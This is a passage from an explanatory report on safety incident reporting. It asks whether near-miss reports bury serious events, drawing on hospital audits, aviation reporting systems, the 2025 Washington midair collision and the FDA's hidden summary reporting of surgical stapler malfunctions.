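CIRS-AINS is a shared reporting system for anaesthesia and intensive care in Germany, run by two professional associations of anaesthetists. Neuhaus and colleagues, some of whom belong to the team that analyses its reports, reviewed 6,013 reports from April 2010 to June 2019. Of these, 58.1% described incidents and 28.8% described near misses. The remaining 13.1% covered other matters, such as complaints or warnings about overwork.

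The system receives 500 to 600 reports a year from 94 clinics, or about six per clinic. The researchers conclude that the objection to near misses has limited force here, because even a clinic with modest resources should be able to handle so few reports.

That is a reasonable judgement, but they did not measure anyone's workload or how long serious events waited for review. The average also covers only what clinics send to the shared system. Six reports a year from an anaesthesia department could mean that staff are very selective or that they hardly report at all. The department's workload would be light either way, but in the second case many dangers would stay hidden.

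The central team analysed and commented on 36.1% of the reports, about 2,200 in nine years. National clinicians in England cover a far smaller share because the German system is so much smaller than theirs. Almost two-thirds of the German reports still received no central comment, and the percentage doesn't show how many of those concerned serious events.

The researchers worried more about the quality of the reports than the number. Between 2015 and the end of the study, the share that described no incident or near miss rose from 7.4% to 20.8%, although the yearly total hardly changed. Staff wrote about conflicts with colleagues, decisions they disagreed with and wards that were always short-staffed. These doctors and nurses seem to have had a different motive from the banks in Takáts's model, which send weak reports to avoid fines. Neuhaus and colleagues suggest that some saw the system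 as the best or only way to get management to listen.

Clearer criteria might have prevented this, though a cap on near misses would not have. The researchers recommend taking these reports into account in future guidelines and training. But they also point out that a warning about staffing can be an important signal in the clinic it came from, even if other clinics can learn nothing from it. Deleting such a warning could leave the cause of a later accident unaddressed.

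Many of the proper reports described recurring problems. In 29% of all reports, staff said that this kind of event happened at least once a month, and in 8% almost daily. Neuhaus and colleagues see this as a sign that clinics know about these dangers and have not dealt with them. Another full review of such dangers would probably add little, and the clinic would do better to spend the time fixing them.

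## Are serious events missed because there are too many reports or too few?

Reviewers can overlook a serious event among many other reports, and they will also miss it if nobody reports it. Researchers can measure how often events are reported by calculating the capture rate. They usually compile a list of events from patients' medical records, then check what share also appear in the hospital's reporting system.

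The Office of Inspector General (OIG), which audits the US health department, has measured this twice for patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) used a random sample of 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008. Doctors reviewed the 420 cases in which the patient had a diagnosis that was not present on arrival, had records that led a nurse reviewer to suspect harm, or had to return to hospital within 30 days. They found 302 harm events, ranging from temporary harm that needed treatment to death.

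The auditors described each event to the hospital where it happened and asked whether an incident reporting system had captured it. The hospitals answered for 293 events, of which their systems had captured 40 (14%). *Incident reporting systems* (Hewitt, Chreim and Forster, 2016) cites a similar comparison in one province's hospitals, where the reporting system held 15% of the incidents reviewers found in patients' charts.

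The auditors warn that 14% may be too low, because they asked about events from two years earlier, and some hospitals may have lost the reports or been reluctant to share them. The list also leaves out events that nobody wrote down. Reviewers would probably find a patient injured by the potassium, but not a case where the bag went back on the shelf. These capture rates therefore cover only harm events. To measure a capture rate for near misses, researchers would usually have to watch people work.

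### Did hospitals get better at capturing harm?

HHS OIG's 2025 follow-up, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, examined harm events among patients discharged in October 2018. Its companion memo, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), gives the sample sizes.

| | 2012 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Patients sampled | 780 | 770 |
| Harm events found in records | 302 | 299 |
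| Events that hospitals answered for | 293 | 266 |
| What counted as capture | Incident reporting systems, including specialised ones such as infection logs | Incident reporting or other surveillance systems |
| Captured | 40 (14%) | 94 (35%) |
| Not captured | 86% | 49% |
| Unclear | – | 16% |

The shares of missed events, 86% in the earlier study and 49% in the later one, aren't directly comparable because the two studies didn't measure quite the same thing. In the later study, hospitals had definitely captured 35% of events, and another 16% were unclear. That study also counted more ways of capturing an event. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the captured events and real-time patient monitoring flagged 40%.

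If staff had reported every captured event that a record review did not flag, their reports would cover about 43 of the 266 events, or 16%, hardly more than the 14% in the earlier study. The true share could be higher, because staff could also have reported some of the events that a record review flagged. But hospitals may have become better at detecting harm without their staff becoming any more willing to fill in forms. OIG's memo treats the change as a sign of improvement, while HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*, a summary page, calls the later results "similar" to those of a decade earlier.

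### Where serious events drop out

In the 2012 study, 40 of the 293 harm events entered a reporting system, and hospitals investigated 28 of those. Investigating all 40 would have added 12 events, far fewer than the 253 that were never reported.

Staff were no better at reporting the worst events. They reported only 2 of the 18 that killed or permanently disabled a patient. The unreported cases included a death from septic shock and four deaths from bleeding after staff gave blood thinners. In the follow-up, hospitals were again no more likely to capture severe events than temporary harm. Even perfect triage would miss events like these because nobody reported them.

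The follow-up does show a larger loss after capture. Of the 48 captured events for which OIG had enough information to trace what happened next, hospitals had investigated only 17. Fierce Healthcare reports that hospitals did not investigate the others because they thought the harm was not preventable, already knew the cause and had dealt with it, or considered the harm a known complication. Lack of time is not among the reported reasons. Hospitals may not want to tell an auditor that they were too busy, but their answers do not support the idea that other reports crowded out these events.

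Compulsory reporting didn't solve the problem either. The memo's auditors judged that hospitals had to report 15 of the 94 captured events to their state or to the federal agency that runs Medicare, but hospitals reported only 5. State rules covered eight of the events, and hospitals told the states about one. The seven they left out included two that contributed to deaths and two that caused permanent harm. Hospitals had already captured these events, so poor detection can't be the reason. Some staff had misunderstood the criteria, and others could not say whether anyone had sent a report.

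### How staff decide what to report

The auditors asked hospital administrators why staff had not reported events in the 2012 study. Administrators thought that staff had not seen 62% of all events as reportable, often because nobody seemed to have made an error or because the harm was an expected side effect. Another 25% were events that staff commonly report but had not reported this time. Staff reported every patient fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 events involving catheters, although catheters are a common cause of harm.

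Hewitt and Chreim (2015), in *Fix and forget or fix and report*, interviewed 40 people at a Canadian teaching hospital about problems that staff could correct on the spot. One nurse described a case very like the potassium bag, in which someone on a frantic shift picks up the wrong intravenous fluid, realises the mistake and puts it back. The nurse had heard that this was a near miss and staff should report it, but said they "would drown in paperwork" if they did.

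Most of the people interviewed fixed such problems without reporting them. A resident saw no need to report an injection of the wrong type of insulin, because the team had noticed the error early and the patient's blood sugar was fine. But a nurse said that a prescription for a hundred times the right dose should be reported even if somebody corrected it in time. The hospital's instructions covered potential as well as actual harm, so both cases were reportable.

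The nurse's prediction about paperwork is believable, but nobody counted how many bags go back on the shelf. Working around a problem also takes time. Hewitt and Chreim cite earlier research in which hospital staff spent an average of 33 minutes per eight-hour shift coping with failures the hospital could have removed. At their own hospital, nurses would open five or six dry alcohol swabs to find a wet one, until somebody asked why the swabs were dry. A report can save time in such cases, but only if someone acts on it.

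Eleven years later, Beecham, Brady and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the report*, found similar uncertainty in a British maternity service. They analysed 400 consecutive incident reports using AI text-analysis tools and interviewed 14 clinicians. Documentation discrepancies appeared in 29% of the reports, communication problems in 26% and problems with moving patients in 26%. Clinicians said staff often did not report near misses, heavy bleeding after birth and babies' admissions to neonatal care, particularly when things turned out well. They said colleagues' behaviour and harm linked to language barriers also often went unreported.

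Some of these clinicians were unsure which events met the threshold and whose job it was to report them, so some events received more than one report and others received none. A single vague rule can therefore produce too many reports and too few at the same time. The 14 clinicians volunteered and all worked at one hospital, so their views may not be typical.

### Blame, feedback and the missing doctors

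Fear of blame helps explain which events go unreported. Nurses in the Canadian hospital's general medicine division mostly believed the reporting system was no longer meant to punish people, though one nurse leader remembered being "petrified" of making an error earlier in her career. Doctors were more sceptical. One told Hewitt and colleagues that people still feared legal trouble, punishment by a superior or a damaged relationship with a colleague. Reports in the maternity service were not anonymous, which discouraged staff from writing about one another.

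Nurses filed 31 of the 40 reports in the 2012 US study. Tarkiainen, Sneck and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Patient Safety Errors by Characterizing Incidents Reported by Medical Imaging Staff*, analysed 7,287 Finnish reports from 2007 to 2017 and found that radiographers filed 62.1% and doctors 7.4%. This is partly because Finland had about five radiographers for every radiologist. Per person, radiographers filed only about 1.6 times as many reports as doctors.

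Fear alone probably doesn't explain this gap, because the Finnish system is anonymous and has a no-blame policy. Doctors may also think that reporting is a nurse's job. A nurse leader in the Canadian study said that few people thought of reporting as a way to improve doctors' work. When doctors file few reports, reviewers may learn less about the decisions doctors make, such as a diagnosis or the choice of an operation.

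Staff may also stop reporting if nothing seems to happen afterwards. One midwife told Beecham and colleagues that she had often suggested improvements on the form but could not remember ever getting a response. Others received stock replies such as "we are recruiting". *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* (Beecham, Brady and colleagues, 2025) also lists poor feedback, fear of consequences and extra workload as barriers to reporting across 15 studies from seven countries.

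Staff who doubt that a report will change anything are often right. In the 2012 US study, 5 of the 40 reports led to a change in policy. Finnish supervisors proposed improving working methods in 5.7% of cases. Their most common suggestion was to discuss the incident with staff.

Better feedback may change what people report. Hewitt and colleagues also interviewed 45 people in obstetrics and neonatology, which used the same electronic reporting system as general medicine. In general medicine, most reports concerned falls and medication errors that had already happened, a single manager investigated each one, and staff heard little back. In obstetrics and neonatology, reports were typically about communication and near misses, a team from several professions investigated them, and staff received more feedback. The software can't explain this difference because both divisions used it, but they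 also differed in their exposure to lawsuits, their joint training and how they had introduced the system, so feedback may not be the main cause.

### Having too many reports and too few

Over-reporting and under-reporting can coexist because they usually affect different events. A fall happens at a definite moment and is easy to recognise, and nurses have often been trained to report it. A blood clot develops over days, may look like part of the patient's illness and may raise awkward questions about a colleague's decisions. Administrators told HHS OIG that this imbalance could skew resources towards falls and away from complex harm that is harder to detect.

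Suppose a hospital has the following events in a year. The numbers are invented.

| | Events | Share reported | Reports | Never reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and easy to recognise | 1,000 | 60% | 600 | 400 |
| Serious, but rare or embarrassing | 20 | 10% | 2 | 18 |

Reviewers receive 602 reports, of which only two concern the serious events. If the hospital stops accepting half of the reports of common events, reviewers will find those two more easily, but they still won't know about the other 18. If it runs a campaign that raises reporting of common events to 90%, reviewers will receive another 300 reports and still miss the same 18.

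The hospital could do more by looking for the 18 in other ways, such as reading a sample of records, setting up automatic alerts or asking doctors directly. It could also group the common reports to save time. The two measures don't conflict, so a hospital doesn't have to decide whether it has too many reports or too few before it acts.

### More reports of the same amount of harm

The two US studies also show that the number of recorded events can rise while the rate of harm stays almost the same. Doctors found about 387 harm events per 1,000 patients in the 2008 sample and 388 in the 2018 sample. But at the capture rates the auditors measured, hospitals would have recorded about 53 events per 1,000 patients in 2008 and 137 in 2018. A board that looked only at recorded events would have thought harm had more than doubled.

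Some of that increase comes from the later study's wider definition of capture. But if a board counts whatever its systems pick up, a new monitoring system raises the count just as staff being more willing to report does.

Reports from Finnish imaging departments rose from 10 a year to 1,438 over about ten years, as more hospitals joined the system and a national plan drew attention to patient safety. Tarkiainen and colleagues conclude that the rise doesn't show that complications became more common. Even at the peak, there was only about one report for every 1,700 of the roughly 2.5 million imaging examinations Finland carries out each year, so the count could rise many times over again without any change in safety.

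### Does a near-miss duty change how often staff report harm?

A duty to report near misses could reduce the reporting of harm. A nurse with time for only one form might report a wrong bag that was caught in time instead of an infection. If the number of reports also caused reviewers to fall behind and stop replying, staff might lose interest in reporting anything.

The duty to report near misses could also have the opposite effect, because staff get used to the form and no longer have to decide whether an event was harmful enough to count. That could matter a great deal, since administrators blamed most missing reports on staff who did not think the event was reportable.

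None of these studies compares harm reporting before and after staff were required to report near misses. The US auditors do show that broad expectations are not enough. All 34 hospitals whose administrators they interviewed wanted staff to report any harm and even circumstances that could lead to harm, but none kept a list of reportable events. These were the only hospitals in the 2012 study that had captured any of the events it examined. But there was no comparison with similar hospitals that asked only for harm reports, so nobody can tell whether the broad instructions helped or hurt.

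Before-and-after counts give a little more information. In the hospital system that made reporting anonymous, incident reports rose modestly and near-miss reports rose more. In Pennsylvania, where the law requires near-miss reports, reports of serious events grew along with the total in 2024. In England, reports of deaths grew faster than reports overall after reporting deaths became compulsory. If near misses were displacing harm reports on a large scale, harm reports should have fallen in at least some of these places. But none of these cases isolates the effect of requiring near-miss reports, and a rise in harm reports could also mean more harm. The Finnish researchers had eleven years of reports covering both near misses and harm, but they give the split only for the whole period.

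A better test would measure the capture rate for harm events before and after the duty began, and compare it with the rate in similar hospitals without the duty. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the capture rate from 14% to 10% at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 1,000 harm events from each period. At the rate of harm in the US studies, they would have to review the records of about 2,700 patients from each period. With samples the size of OIG's, they could reliably detect only a drop of about half.

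## What has aviation done with its near-miss reports?

In October 1974, the crew of an airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountaintop. The airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake in the same place and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes how this accident led the United States to set up a national system for sharing such reports.

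In January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's National airport, killing 67 people. Pilots and controllers had been reporting near misses there for years, and radar had recorded thousands of close encounters. The collision is therefore a good case for studying whether a serious warning can get lost among too many reports.

### NASA's confidential reports

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), but NASA runs it. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, quotes the FAA as recognising that its power to punish people would discourage them from using the system. Reporting is voluntary and open to anyone in aviation.

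Pilots who have broken a rule also gain some protection by reporting it. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA may still find that they committed a violation, but it won't fine them or suspend their licence if they sent a report within 10 days. This applies only if the violation was inadvertent, didn't involve a crime or an accident, and doesn't show that the pilot is unfit to fly, and if the pilot had no violation in the previous five years.

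Some reports are therefore an easy way for pilots to protect themselves, like the defensive reports in Takáts's model. A pilot who may have broken a rule has a good reason to file a report, even if nobody will learn much from it. But the pilot has to describe an actual event, which probably makes the report more useful than a bank's note about an ordinary customer.

NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, although it received only 8,846 in February 2026. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 53% of these and controllers sent 3%. Two analysts, who are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen each report within five working days. They combine accounts of the same event and choose which reports to analyse further. They may phone the reporter, because NASA removes the name only after the analysis.

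Most reports get only an initial read. The system's director said in an older InvestigateWest article that about ten part-time experts read every report within three days but fully processed only 20%. The Flight Safety Foundation seems to say that analysts chose about 13% of reports for the public database from 2008 to 2011. Current figures may differ.

If a report describes a hazard that needs attention, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it, though it can't order anyone to act. In 2023, for example, it told the FAA that two charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern, and the FAA arranged a correction.

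NASA's published totals allow a rough check on whether more reports led to fewer alerts. The last row is approximate because NASA rounded the latest totals.

| Period | Reports a year | Alerts a year | Alerts per 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1976 to December 2013 | 30,000 | 156 | 5.2 |
| 2014 to 2023 | 93,000 | 156 | 1.7 |
| January 2024 to March 2026 | 103,000 | 320 | 3 |

Reports tripled between the first two periods, but the number of alerts a year stayed the same. Analysts may have been too busy to issue more, as the director told InvestigateWest that the system had been "flat-funded since 1997". The number of hazards may also have stayed the same, since ten reports of the same faded runway marking justify only one alert.

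NASA issued twice as many alerts in the latest period although reports rose only slightly, so the volume of reports can't be the only thing that determines the number of alerts. Staffing or the threshold for an alert may also have changed. The totals don't show whether the most serious reports waited longer, so they aren't enough to tell whether other reports crowded those out.

### The European duty to report

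European law makes far more reporting compulsory. Under Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, pilots, controllers, engineers and others must report any occurrence on a published list within 72 hours of learning of it. Their employer then has another 72 hours to pass the report to the national authority. The law also bars employers from punishing people who report, except in cases such as wilful misconduct.

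The regulation is meant to control the quality of reports as well as their number. Each report must contain certain standard information, and authorities must check that database entries are consistent with the original reports. They must also grade the risk, now using the European Risk Classification Scheme. The national databases feed a shared European one, so that other countries can learn of a danger seen in one.

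The law also regulates follow-up, which ASRS leaves to the organisations that receive its alerts. If an airline or other organisation finds an actual or potential safety risk, it must normally send the authority its preliminary analysis within 30 days and the final results within three months. These deadlines make it harder for an organisation to file a report and then ignore it. But they apply to minor risks as well as serious ones, so an organisation short of analysts could meet every deadline by reviewing every case superficially.

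The United States also has a compulsory list, though it applies to controllers. By the end of their shift, they must report events such as a suspected loss of separation between aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board's final report on the Washington collision, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), counts 172,518 such reports for the airspace around National airport from March 2013 to March 2024, or about 43 a day. Only 90 of them, about one in 1,900, described close calls between helicopters and airplanes. Someone reading the reports as they arrived would have found one of these about every six weeks.

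### A wider definition of runway incursion

In October 2007, the FAA broadened its definition of a *runway incursion*. The old definition required an aircraft, vehicle or person on the ground to create a collision hazard or come too close to an aircraft that was taking off or landing. The new one, adopted from the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, covers any incorrect presence on the protected area of a runway. A van that crosses a runway without permission now counts even if no aircraft is near.

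The FAA grades most incursions by severity. In category A, the aircraft or vehicles narrowly avoid a collision. In category B, there is a significant chance of a collision, and someone may have to act quickly to avoid it. In category C, there is ample time or distance to avoid one. In category D, which includes the van on the empty runway, there is no immediate danger.

The FAA counted 370 runway incursions in 2007 under the old definition and 891 under the new one. Both counts included 24 serious incursions (categories A and B), so their share of the total fell from 6.5% to 2.7%. The total rose to 1,009 in 2008 and was 951 in 2009. Serious incursions fell from 25 in 2008 to 12 in 2009 and 6 in 2010.

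The fall in serious incursions would be surprising if the extra reports had drawn attention away from them. The FAA also kept a separate target for categories A and B, so managers could still see whether these were rising. But the fall may be explained by a campaign the FAA had begun in August 2007 to improve runway markings, signs and training. The counts also don't show how long investigators spent on each case. The change is therefore weak evidence against crowding out. It does show that an agency can more than double the number of events it counts and still track the worst ones, provided it grades them separately.

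### The collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, American Airlines flight 5342 was approaching National airport from the south with 64 people on board. An Army Black Hawk with a crew of three was flying down the Potomac on Helicopter Route 4, which ran along the river's east bank. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, her testimony to Congress as the safety board's chair, Homendy (2026) recounts the last minutes before the collision.

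About five minutes before the collision, the tower controller asked the airliner's crew to switch from runway 1 to runway 33, and they agreed. The approach to runway 33 took them over the east bank of the river and across Route 4.

Two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the airliner. Poor radio reception kept them from hearing the word "circling", which meant that the airliner was going to turn. The instructor pilot said he had the traffic in sight and asked to use *visual separation*, which makes a pilot responsible for seeing the other aircraft and keeping clear of it. The controller approved. It was dark, and flight 5342 was one of five airplanes approaching from the south.

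The same controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters, although there were enough staff to split the job. In the last two minutes he and the pilots on his frequency made 29 transmissions, and the number of aircraft he was responsible for rose to 12. An automatic alert warned him of the conflict. About 20 seconds before the collision, he asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the airliner and told them to pass behind it. Someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone button at that moment, which blocked the words "pass behind that". The instructor again said he had the aircraft in sight.

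The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet, half a mile from the airport, killing everyone aboard both. General Aviation News (2026) calls it the nation's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001.

Route 4 had a published altitude of 200 feet in this area. Even at that height, a helicopter over the riverbank would have passed only about 75 feet below an airliner on a normal approach to runway 33. The gap was smaller farther from the bank. Anyone with the charts could therefore have calculated that the route was hazardous, even if no one had ever reported a near miss on it.

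### What the records held

Within weeks of the collision, investigators had the first counts of close encounters near the airport from Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), a data-sharing programme supported by the FAA. Between October 2021 and December 2024, the airport had 944,179 commercial operations. In 15,214 cases, an airplane and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. In 85 of these, they came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

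Most of the 15,214 encounters were probably not near misses in any useful sense. A helicopter pilot who has an airliner in sight can safely pass within a mile of it, and the radar data don't show when pilots were using visual separation. The 85 closest encounters are more worrying. They averaged about two a month, and the airplane was arriving in every one.

Another FAA radar system, used mainly to study how efficiently traffic flows, showed a similar pattern over a longer period. Between January 2018 and February 2025, it recorded 348 encounters in which an airplane and a helicopter on Route 1 or 4 came within 500 feet of each other. A map of the wider encounters, made after the accident, showed a cluster at the collision site. The system also showed that 260 of 523 helicopter flights on that part of Route 4 had flown above the published altitude at least once.

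People had also described the danger in words. The table shows how many reports the NTSB obtained. The first three rows cover reports related to National Airport, and the last covers the whole Army.

| Type of report | Period | All reports | Close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports | Feb 2020 – Oct 2024 | 16,116 | 85 |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | Jan 2011 – Aug 2023 | 520 | 26 |
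| Controllers' compulsory reports | Mar 2013 – Mar 2024 | 172,518 | 90 |
| Army near-miss reports | Oct 2019 – Feb 2025 | 24 | 0 |

ASRS held another 33 reports from 1988 to 2024. In one, a pilot landing on runway 33 said that a helicopter pilot had confirmed seeing the airplane but then seemed to turn into its path. Controllers wrote that handling helicopters and airplanes at the same time was difficult. In April 2024, a pilot who had passed about 300 feet above a helicopter while flying another approach asked for better separation from helicopters on the river. Together, these reports described most of what went wrong in January 2025.

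### Who had the data, and what they did with it

No organisation had all the data. The FAA's air traffic arm had access to radar data and most kinds of report. ASIAS had access to some radar data but did not actively monitor the close encounters in it. PSA Airlines, which operated flight 5342, could see its own pilots' reports and shared airline data but not the FAA's radar measurements. The Army did not take part in ASIAS, ask the FAA for data or collect flight data from its helicopters for safety purposes, and its own system contained no near misses from the area.

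Public access had also worsened. The FAA stopped updating its public database of near midair collisions in 2021 because of a software change, although it still kept the reports internally.

The FAA designed a system called Aviation Risk Identification and Assessment to triage encounters between aircraft automatically. It measures how close aircraft are and how fast they are converging, then sends the riskiest encounters to human reviewers. Between June 2022 and May 2025, it flagged 874 encounters around the airport, or about 24 a month. The reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. The NTSB found that the reviewers relied on subjective judgement and mostly checked whether people had complied with the rules. They also did not normally look up voluntary reports about the same events.

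If the helicopter pilot had the airliner in sight and the controller had approved visual separation, everyone may have followed the rules. A reviewer who checks only for compliance can close the case, even if a route repeatedly brings aircraft too close together. In 2022 the FAA began a deeper review that could look for causes across many encounters, but the agency stopped after three months to revise the process and still had not introduced it nationwide when the board finished its investigation.

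Some common measures made National airport look fairly safe, but one of them missed the encounters closest to the runway. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that first warns pilots of nearby traffic and then, if necessary, instructs them to climb or descend. Near National it issued 13.9 such instructions per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7, so the airport ranked 114th of the 257 that the FAA tracked. The system does not issue these instructions below 900 feet on descent, partly to avoid false alarms. The crew of flight 5342 received a traffic warning about 20 seconds before the collision but no instruction to climb.

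Many events also went unreported. A former quality specialist at the tower told investigators that controllers often failed to keep enough distance between aircraft, that most of these cases went unreported, and that managers discouraged reports because they made the tower "look bad". She said she had suffered retaliation for raising her concerns. This is one person's account, but *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026), a presentation by the head of the investigation's safety data group, also lists fear of retaliation among the board's findings about the air traffic organisation.

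### Was the warning buried, or was it nobody's job?

The argument that the pattern was buried among other reports rests mostly on the raw totals. With 43 compulsory reports a day, and one about a helicopter and an airplane every six weeks, a tired reader could easily have missed it. So could anyone looking at 15,214 encounters, most of them harmless. The search also looks easier in hindsight than it was, because investigators knew which airport, route and kinds of aircraft to look for. An analyst in 2024 would have had to compare many airports and many kinds of conflict.

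But reviewers could have filtered these records instead of reading them all in order. A search for helicopters would have found the 90 compulsory reports, and a stricter distance limit cuts the 15,214 encounters to 85. The automatic system had already reduced the radar data to 24 cases a month, which would take only 48 hours to review at two hours each. Reviewers had these cases and still did not recognise the danger, so having fewer other reports would not have solved the problem.

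The investigation also found no sign that the FAA had missed the pattern because its analysts were too busy with near misses. After the accident, the FAA used radar data to look for conflicts on helicopter routes at other airports around the country. It could probably have done this earlier. In March 2025, FlightGlobal quoted Homendy as saying the FAA could have used the data "any time".

The idea that nobody was responsible fits better, though not exactly. The FAA had an office whose job was to analyse safety data continuously. FAA rules also required regional directors to review helicopter charts every year, but the agency could not produce records of any reviews of the Washington chart. After a near miss between an airplane and a military helicopter in May 2013, tower staff formed a working group on helicopters. Its efforts were largely informal, and according to Price, nobody adopted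 its proposals for making Route 4 safer.

So people noticed the danger and tried to address it. But it seems that no person or office was required to combine the radar data with the reports, decide whether the route itself was acceptable, and change it if it wasn't. The FAA told investigators that its formal risk reviews begin when somebody changes the airspace system or identifies an existing safety issue. Route 4 was already in place, and as long as reviewers treated each encounter as a separate event, nothing required a review of the route.

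The lack of a collision may also have reassured people, as safe landings did in the space shuttle programme. Homendy testified that visual separation had worked so often that the controller probably expected it to work again. In the probable cause statement on its investigation page, the NTSB blames the FAA for placing a helicopter route close to a runway approach, failing to regularly review routes and available data, and failing to act on recommendations. It also blames the air traffic system's reliance on visual separation.

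### What the safety board recommended

On 11 March 2025, before issuing its final report, the board urged the FAA to close part of Route 4 whenever airplanes were landing on runway 33 or taking off in the opposite direction, and to find another route for helicopters. Three days later, the FAA removed that part of the route altogether. Years of near misses had not led to this change, which came about six weeks after the accident.

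In its final report, adopted in January 2026, the board made another 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. It said the FAA should actually carry out its annual reviews of helicopter routes, design the routes with vertical separation from airport approaches, and show the routes on airline pilots' charts. The board also wants more aircraft to receive traffic data directly from other aircraft, and it asked the FAA to study whether collision-avoidance systems could give instructions at lower altitudes. In simulations of the accident, a newer system that could give instructions down to 300 feet reduced the risk of a near collision by more than 90%.

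Price's presentation notes that the FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter, which helps explain why the agency's first estimates conflicted with later ones. It makes two recommendations to the FAA on this and related problems, and three to the Army, which had no flight data monitoring for its helicopters and little voluntary reporting. Several of these recommendations concern the use of safety data. The presentation does not list an excess of near-miss reports as a problem.

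### What helps aviation reporting work

Aviation has some advantages that hospitals mostly lack. The people who report are trained to notice when a flight departs from normal, and standard procedures define what normal is. A pilot can write that a helicopter was at 800 feet where the limit was 200, and an analyst who has flown the same kind of aircraft will immediately understand why that matters. In a hospital, doctors and nurses may not agree on whether a complication was anyone's error.

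These advantages disappear when the procedure is unclear. The Washington helicopter chart described the altitudes on its routes as both "maximum" and "recommended", and Route 4 had no fixed boundary on either side. Some Army pilots assumed that staying at or below the published altitude kept them clear of airliners, so they had little reason to report a near miss.

Radar gives aviation an independent check on what people report, much as medical records do for harm in hospitals. Pilots filed about 18 reports a year of close calls with helicopters near the airport, while radar recorded an average of 5.6 encounters a month within 500 feet on the two routes. These figures can't be used to calculate the share of encounters that pilots reported, because they cover different kinds of event and somewhat different periods. But a safety office that compared them regularly would notice if reports stopped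 while encounters continued. The Army couldn't make this comparison because it had neither reports nor flight data.

It also helps that accident investigators are separate from the regulator, as in Britain. This independence allowed the safety board to criticise the FAA's management of the airspace. If the FAA alone had investigated, it would have had to judge its own route and reviewers.

The NTSB is independent of the FAA, but it could not search the confidential data for precursors. Under a 2012 agreement with ASIAS, it may request information only about specific US airline accidents, and ASIAS's executive board must approve each request. Airlines and unions may share more if they know that outsiders can't browse their data. But this restriction meant that the investigators best placed to challenge the FAA could request the airlines' confidential data on Washington only after the accident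 there had killed 67 people.

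## What happened when other regulators widened or narrowed what must be reported?

When a regulator changes a reporting rule, researchers can compare reviews from before and after the change to test whether near misses crowd out serious events. Regulators of medical devices, nuclear plants, computer networks and automated vehicles have changed such rules or tried to. They often argued that fewer or simpler reports would let staff concentrate on what matters, but they seldom checked whether this happened.

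### Surgical staplers and the hidden spreadsheets

In the United States, medical device manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused. They must also report any malfunction that would be likely to cause a death or serious injury if it happened again. A surgical stapler, for example, cuts tissue and seals it with staples. If one jams but the surgeon sews up the blood vessel in time, the manufacturer must still report the near miss because the next patient might bleed to death.

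In KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, the former FDA official Larry Kessler recalls that after scandals over under-reporting, rule changes allowed criminal penalties for device companies. About 15 reviewers were soon receiving thousands of reports a month, many so similar that he called reading them one by one "mind-numbing". Takáts's model also predicts more reports when penalties rise, but these reports were not necessarily weak, since many reports of the same device jamming can all be true.

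Kessler's solution was the Alternative Summary Reporting programme. A manufacturer could apply for an exemption for a well-known problem and send the FDA a spreadsheet every quarter, half-year or year instead of individual reports. Reviewers could then look for new problems or a sudden rise in old ones. Companies still had to report every death individually. The FDA extended the programme to staplers in January 2001, according to Medtech Insight's *FDA Quietly Sunsetting Summary Reporting Program For Adverse Events*.

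The programme probably saved a lot of time. In 2017 companies used it to report about 481,000 injuries and malfunctions. Reading that many reports at 10 minutes each would take about 80,000 hours, or a year's work for 45 people.

But the programme covered much more than near misses. RAPS, an association for regulatory specialists, cites FDA data showing that the agency accepted more than 190,000 injury reports and 45,000 malfunction reports under the programme in the first nine months of 2018. About four-fifths of these reports were therefore about injuries.

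The FDA also kept the spreadsheets out of MAUDE, the public database that doctors and engineers search for faulty devices. After a stapler locked up during an appendix operation, the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski searched MAUDE and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. In 2016, MAUDE received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the hidden database received nearly 10,000 malfunction reports.

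Comparisons between manufacturers were misleading too. Medtronic, whose subsidiary Covidien makes staplers, used the exemption, while its main competitor, Ethicon, said it did not. A surgeon comparing the two companies' public records would have seen differences in how they reported as well as in how their staplers performed. A consultant told KFF Health News that sales representatives could print out only the public reports to persuade doctors to switch.

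According to KFF Health News' *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database*, the FDA received nearly 110,000 reports of malfunctions or injuries from 2011 to 2018, and more than 56,000 of them were not public. These totals make the public record look less empty than the 2016 figures do, partly because the later count includes problems with staples as well as staplers. Experts told KFF Health News that these were two names for the same problem, so a surgeon who searched only for "stapler" would also have missed many of the public reports.

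### Who noticed, and what changed

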